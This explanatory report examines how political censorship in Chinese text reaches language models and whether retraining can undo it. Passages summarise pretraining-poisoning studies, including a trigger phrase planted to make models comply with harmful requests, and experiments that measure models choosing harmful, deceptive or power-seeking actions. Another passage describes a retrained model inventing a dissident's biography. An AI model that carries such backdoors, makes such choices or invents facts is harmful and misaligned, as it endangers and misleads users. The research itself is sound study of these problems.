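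The correlations can't show that the corpus caused the model's views. Each is calculated from only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora are so similar politically (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's views would probably correlate almost as strongly with a corpus it wasn't trained on as with its own. Ceron and colleagues present the results as associations.

The two studies used different models and questions, so the disagreement between them may be smaller than it looks. Both found that post-training makes a political slant stronger or more consistent. For Chinese censorship, this means a one-sided answer from a finished chatbot is poor evidence of how one-sided its corpus was. Post-training could turn a weak tendency in the base model into a firm position, or remove a strong one.

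### Which symptoms point to which source

The table lists the likeliest source of each symptom, along with the main alternative that a researcher would need to rule out.

| Symptom | Likeliest source | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An error message, or text that appears and then vanishes | Filter | A technical fault |
| The same refusal on many sensitive topics | Post-training | Filter |
| Help with a task abroad but not in China | Post-training | Caution learned from reports of arrests |
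| A stock statement in place of the usual reasoning | Post-training | Filter |
| Accurate facts in the reasoning that the answer leaves out | Post-training | An ordinary summary that omits details |
| A fluent slant, stronger in the censored language, in a model from an unregulated developer | Corpus | Post-training mainly in English |
| A similar slant in every language | Post-training | Slant that spread from one language to others |
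| Invented facts that change with each attempt | Gap in the corpus | Post-training that suppressed the true answer |
| A base model that finds the true account unusually improbable | Gap in the corpus | An event that few people wrote about anywhere |

Several symptoms together are more convincing than any one alone. If a model refuses a question in Chinese but answers it accurately in English, and its base version completes the facts correctly in Chinese, post-training or a filter is almost certainly responsible. If the base version fails in Chinese but succeeds in English, the Chinese part of the corpus is the more likely cause.

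A very small amount of post-training can have an effect similar to that of a one-sided corpus. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a post-trained Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten stock answers, the rate was 82 percent. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship. Alibaba may already have trained the original model to be careful about Taiwan, which could have made the examples more effective.

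Developers often use one model's replies to train another. Suppose an American company post-trains its model on answers from a Chinese one, and a few dozen of those answers repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Tests would correctly trace the American model's slant to post-training, even though no one at the company chose it. The Chinese model might have learned the position from its pretraining corpus, its own post-training or a third model.

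A model can also learn to refuse during pretraining. If a recent corpus includes model-written refusals, a base model could refuse a question about Tiananmen Square before any post-training. A researcher who treats refusals as a sign of post-training would then blame the wrong stage.

Corpus effects and post-training effects are hardest to separate in models from Chinese developers. A company that follows both the national standards for training data and the rules for chatbots will have gaps in its corpus on the same subjects its finished model refuses to discuss. Comparing sensitive topics with mild ones therefore can't separate the two effects, and the company's base model may lack the facts that would reveal what post-training suppressed.

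## Whether later training can undo what pretraining taught

A developer who wants to correct a censored model may have to remove refusals, change a slant, or teach the model facts it never learned. Refusals are the easiest to remove. The evidence about them is also the most direct, because researchers have tested models that a Chinese company censored. Most experiments on slant and missing facts used text about other subjects, such as printers, rivers and the behavior of AI systems, so they apply to censorship only by analogy.

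### Removing refusals

In 2025, two American companies retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions that it had refused or answered with stock statements. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and trained its version, R1 1776, with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, in April. The model's page lists about 350,000 multilingual training examples on subjects with reported biases, plus 110,000 about safety (Microsoft, 2025).

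Both models now answer almost every question on the subjects that R1 censored. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 English questions that the original R1 had censored, and it refused none of them. Microsoft tested both models with about 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, on subjects that R1 had blocked. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent of them, and R1 1776 did equally well.

Perplexity reports in *R1 1776* that the retrained model matches the original in math and reasoning. But Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at math problems in Chinese, while MAI-DS-R1 had not. Retraining a model on political topics can apparently damage an unrelated skill, and a developer who tests only in English could miss the damage.

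The retraining probably taught the model few new facts. According to its Azure catalog entry, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for the training examples. R1 couldn't supply facts it didn't have, although Microsoft describes the aim as filling "information gaps". Naseh and colleagues got full answers from the original R1 to 97.9 percent of the censored questions without changing its weights. Full answers aren't necessarily accurate, but they suggest that R1 had learned something about most of these subjects.

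Refusals that later training removed can return when a model is compressed. Companies often compress a model before offering it to customers, by rounding its weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 8. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared the compressed and full versions of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The compressed version refused ten groups of subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and COVID-19, while the full version refused none of them.

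One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had tested the full version during development but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A plausible explanation is that retraining had changed many weights only slightly, so rounding them during compression undid part of the change and the old behavior returned.

Results for this family of models also depend on the test. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight model refused to discuss a wide range of Chinese political subjects. Naseh and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model and found that it censored its answers to only 0.15 percent of their questions. Different prompt wording or software settings might explain the gap. A low refusal rate on a single test is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of censorship.

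### What remains when the refusals are gone

A model that answers every question may still give the government's account. No one seems to have measured how often the two retrained models do this. Perplexity had people and AI judges rate answers to more than 1,000 multilingual prompts, but its measure combined evasion with "overly sanitized" answers. Microsoft scored answers from 0 to 4 for relevance, so a fluent, one-sided answer could get the top score. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from R1 and from the training data. R1 wrote the answers used for the retraining, so any slant in them could have passed into the new model.

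Naseh and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they compared R1 1776's answers with those they had obtained from the original R1. They had two OpenAI models pick the more accurate answer to 600 of the questions. o3 chose the original R1's answer 62.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 chose it 58.2 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 also compared both sets of answers with those of a third OpenAI model, which the researchers treated as relatively unbiased about China, and rated the original R1's answer as closer in 69.8 percent of cases.

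Naseh and colleagues suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased, but an answer can differ from the reference because it favors Beijing, is too hostile to Beijing, or is simply wrong. The one example they print is simply wrong. R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a coauthor of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 correctly marked both claims as false. The original R1 had correctly linked him to the Democracy Wall movement of the 1970s and said that he signed the charter. R1 1776's errors make Qin more prominent in the opposition than he was, which Chinese propaganda would be unlikely to do.

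### Slant that survives post-training

Only one experiment has tested whether the effect of training on state media lasts through post-training. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on state media, and the resulting slant remained after post-training on a few thousand sample replies. Commercial developers use far more, and the evidence on heavier post-training comes from experiments on other subjects.

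Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted false claims and product preferences in pretraining text. They trained models of five sizes, with 604 million to 7 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Invented conversations, each favoring one side of a comparison, made up 0.1 percent of the text. Fifty comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and fifty were factual comparisons in which the favored answer was false, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

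The researchers then post-trained the models on sample replies and on people's preferences between replies. To test a belief, they asked a question that they had kept out of training and compared the probabilities of two answers:

belief planted if p(favored answer) > p(other answer)

The models still favored the planted answers more often than models trained without the invented conversations. One model with 7 billion weights answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states that fit this answer.

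This training data was much more concentrated than propaganda usually is. It made up a tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, and covered 4,000 questions, 40 for each of the 100 pairs. That is about 25,000 tokens per question, and because the exchanges were short, the models probably saw each one hundreds of times. State-coordinated media makes up a larger share of Chinese web text, but it covers thousands of subjects and is rarely written as questions and answers.

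Post-training did erase one behavior the researchers had planted. They had added conversations meant to make the models comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. The post-training data included many safe replies to harmful requests, and afterward these models were no less safe than ordinary ones. The same data probably contained little or nothing about the length of the Yangtze. This suggests that post-training mainly corrects the behavior its examples cover and leaves the rest of what the model learned in place.

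*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the paper by Zhang and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues as showing that unwanted behavior learned from a small fraction of the pretraining text can survive post-training.

Tice and colleagues, who varied what their models read about AI systems, provide clearer figures. They gave all their models the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. After this training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made harmful choices 34 percent of the time, down from 45 percent. The model that had read examples of well-behaved AI stayed at 9 percent. About 70 percent of the gap between the two models therefore remained, although the added instruction means the gaps before and after post-training were measured slightly differently.

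The result for harmful examples was different. After both models had gone through post-training, the one that had read extra stories about dangerous AI throughout pretraining was less likely to choose harmful actions than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. Harmful examples did have a lasting effect in other versions of the experiment, where the researchers added them at different times.

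If censored text works similarly, a model that has read a lot of propaganda might be easier to correct than one that has read almost nothing about the subject. This is speculation, since a villainous robot is probably easier to recognize than a slanted news report. The experiment is also limited because the researchers trained each model only once. Their safety examples dealt mostly with misuse and offensive content, while the test measured deception and power-seeking, so post-training aimed at those behaviors might have closed more of the gap.

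### Evidence that post-training sets a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Value Drifts*. They started with base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. They trained each on sample replies from either WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, or Alpaca, a set of tasks written by software.

At intervals during the training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent. The change in a stance is then:

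drift = probability of the stance after training − probability before training

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Both runs started from the same base model, so the sample replies must have caused the difference.

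Training on preferences between replies usually changed the model's stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, where the better and worse replies tend to take the same stance, so training on them doesn't push the model toward a different one. When they built pairs with opposing stances, preference training did shift the model's stances. But even with a standard dataset, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

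These findings are compatible with those on planted claims because the experiments make different comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training, while Tice and colleagues compared models that had different pretraining but the same post-training. Suppose that two base models praise a government in 80 and 50 percent of their answers, and that post-training halves both figures, to 40 and 25 percent. Comparing each model before and after post-training shows drops of 40 and 25 points, which supports the conclusion that post-training is what matters. Comparing the finished models shows a gap of 15 points, which supports the equally correct conclusion that the slant from pretraining survived.

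The subjects also differ. People often ask chatbots about immigration, so WildChat contains many replies on it for a model to imitate. They rarely ask how the 2015 crackdown on Chinese lawyers began, so a model's answers on that kind of subject depend mostly on its pretraining text.

Censorship also affects the facts a model learns, not just its stance. Training on sample replies can teach a model to sound neutral about China's legal system while it still draws its facts from state media. This kind of test might count its answer as neutral even if it left out every arrest. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training and left the influence of pretraining to future work.

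### Whether a correction lasts

Even a successful correction may not be permanent, because other developers often train a published model further for their own purposes. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. Their theory compares the model to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. When further training disturbs the model, the change in how well it fits each earlier dataset is roughly:

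change in fit ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset

If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the post-training data, further training should damage the model's fit to the post-training data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining corpus. But the theorem behind this estimate assumes the model learned all the text at once. Real models learn text in order, and the latest text often has extra influence, so the experiments are a better guide than the theorem.

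Ji and colleagues trained three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on sample replies and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training back toward the base model gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were clear, such as 0.167 against 0.235, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This may be partly because earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

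In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. The models given the most examples in the first stage started out best, but deteriorated fastest in the second and ended up worst. This effect grew with the size of the model, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

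Training on unsafe replies would make almost any model less safe, whatever it had learned first, so the deterioration doesn't prove that the models were returning to behavior learned in pretraining. A better test would be to train a corrected model on unrelated text and see whether the old behavior came back.

If elasticity is real, a model trained further would drift back toward what it learned in pretraining. Political refusals would weaken, because developers usually add them in post-training. A slant from the pretraining corpus would grow stronger again, so a developer who had corrected it would have to check the model after every later round of training.

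### Facts the model never learned

Retraining can't bring out a fact that isn't in the weights, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main experiment on whether later training can add one. The researchers removed hazardous technical material from pretraining text to produce models that would be hard to misuse even if outsiders retrained them. Later training was slow to fill the gaps left by the filtering. Tice and colleagues, who built their own baseline from the project's unfiltered model, describe the filtered models as deeply ignorant of the targeted subjects.

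Gaps that persist through later training are useful for safety, but they also make a censored model harder to repair. If filters can create a lasting gap on purpose, censors could create one by accident, and the Chinese data standards require developers to apply similar political filters. The analogy is imperfect because technical competence depends on many connected facts and skills, while a few paragraphs can state the date, place and outcome of a massacre. Censors also tend to miss some material, such as passing mentions in articles on other subjects and full accounts in other languages.

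Short political facts may therefore be easier to teach. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in models by training them on many documents, and the same method should work for true claims.

Question-and-answer training is a riskier way to fill a gap in a model's knowledge, because a model rewarded for answering every question may learn to make up answers when it doesn't know them. Such training would be expected to produce errors like R1 1776's about Qin Yongmin, but one example can't establish the cause.

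The usual tests check whether a model refuses or gives an irrelevant answer, so they don't detect when it invents a life story for a dissident. A simple check would be to ask about dissidents who don't exist. A well-corrected model should respond that it has no information about them, so it should decline nearly all of these questions.

### Comparing the remedies

The evidence supports a rough ranking of the remedies by what each can do. The ranking in the table is a judgment, because no one has tested these remedies against each other on a censored model.

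| Remedy | Refusals | Slant | Missing facts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More uncensored text in the same language | Little effect | Good, with enough text | Good | Low if added late, high if the developer starts again |
| Different weights or labels for sources | Little effect | Partial | None | Low before pretraining, high afterward |
| Retrieving documents at answer time | Partial | Depends on the documents | Good for that answer | Small, but paid on every answer |
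| Post-training in the affected language | Good | Good on the subjects it covers | Poor | Moderate |

Adding text late in training takes much less computation than starting again. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good examples, mixed with the same amount of earlier text, at the end of base-model training. After post-training, the model chose harmful actions in 15.2 percent of situations. A model that had received about ten times as many examples throughout training did only slightly better, at 13.2 percent. At the rate of a full training run, the extra billion tokens would take about 36 hours of processor time, compared with 20,000 for the full run. The late addition lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 percentage points, while the longer treatment lowered them by 4.

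For censored subjects, finding the text is the harder problem. China Digital Times, a news organization that tracks Chinese censorship, keeps an archive of articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 of them, less than a twentieth as many as the scripted articles Waight and colleagues used. Writing from Taiwan and Hong Kong is far more plentiful, but its authors are different and have other concerns. A developer could also use software to rewrite the surviving accounts in many forms, but this could multiply any errors in them.

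Developers can make fuller use of the critical texts that censors left by giving them more weight in training. If a corpus has 5 critical texts and 150 favorable ones, repeating each critical text ten times raises the critical share from 3 to 25 percent. The model still gets only the facts in those five texts, and it may memorize their wording. Labeling sources by reliability looks less promising. Signs of reliability made little difference in experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues and by Slocum and colleagues, though neither team tested state media.

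Retrieval searches for documents about the question and gives them to the model with it, without changing the model's weights. This can work even with a model that censors its answers to direct questions. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarize or translate 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and the deleted Chinese articles, which they had first translated into English. They saw no sign of censorship in either task. This shows that R1's refusals depend heavily on the form of the request, though it doesn't show that the summaries were balanced.

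Retrieved documents can reintroduce the slant, however, because a search in Chinese may return the same scripted news that slanted the pretraining corpus. Retrieval helps most when someone has chosen the sources carefully.

There is some direct evidence that post-training in the affected language can help. When Waight and colleagues translated their sample replies into Chinese, the slant from scripted news weakened, even though the replies weren't written to correct it. Bhatia and colleagues measured rapid changes, which also suggests that a modest number of Chinese examples might shift a model's stance on the subjects they cover. The cost depends on the model's size, and Naseh and colleagues think academic researchers can't afford to retrain one as large as R1, which has 671 billion weights.

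### What to correct toward

Every remedy requires someone to decide what counts as a corrected answer, and critics can reasonably object that no neutral standard exists. Perplexity, an American company, describes R1 1776 as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but it chose the 300 topics and judged the results itself. Naseh and colleagues used an OpenAI model as their neutral reference, although other OpenAI models describe China more favorably in Chinese than in English. The methods work for any target, so a government could call its own retraining a correction. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad values could use them too.

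The objection is much weaker for facts than for opinions, because a developer can correct a factual error without having a neutral view of the Communist Party. Documents can settle whether Qin Yongmin coauthored Charter 08, and the same is true of dates, arrests and the wording of laws.

For opinions, a developer can follow a fair procedure without claiming to know the right answer. If the aim is a corpus that doesn't exclude ideas from the start, as Yang and Roberts suggest, the developer should add the accounts that censors removed, keep the government's own, and state clearly whose view each one is. People could still disagree about how much of each to include.

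Training a model to be neutral on everything is a poor substitute for correcting what pretraining taught it. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made their models more neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking a position. Many people would accept neutrality on abortion, but a model that takes no position on whether soldiers shot civilians on the night of 3 June 1989 gives an inaccurate answer.
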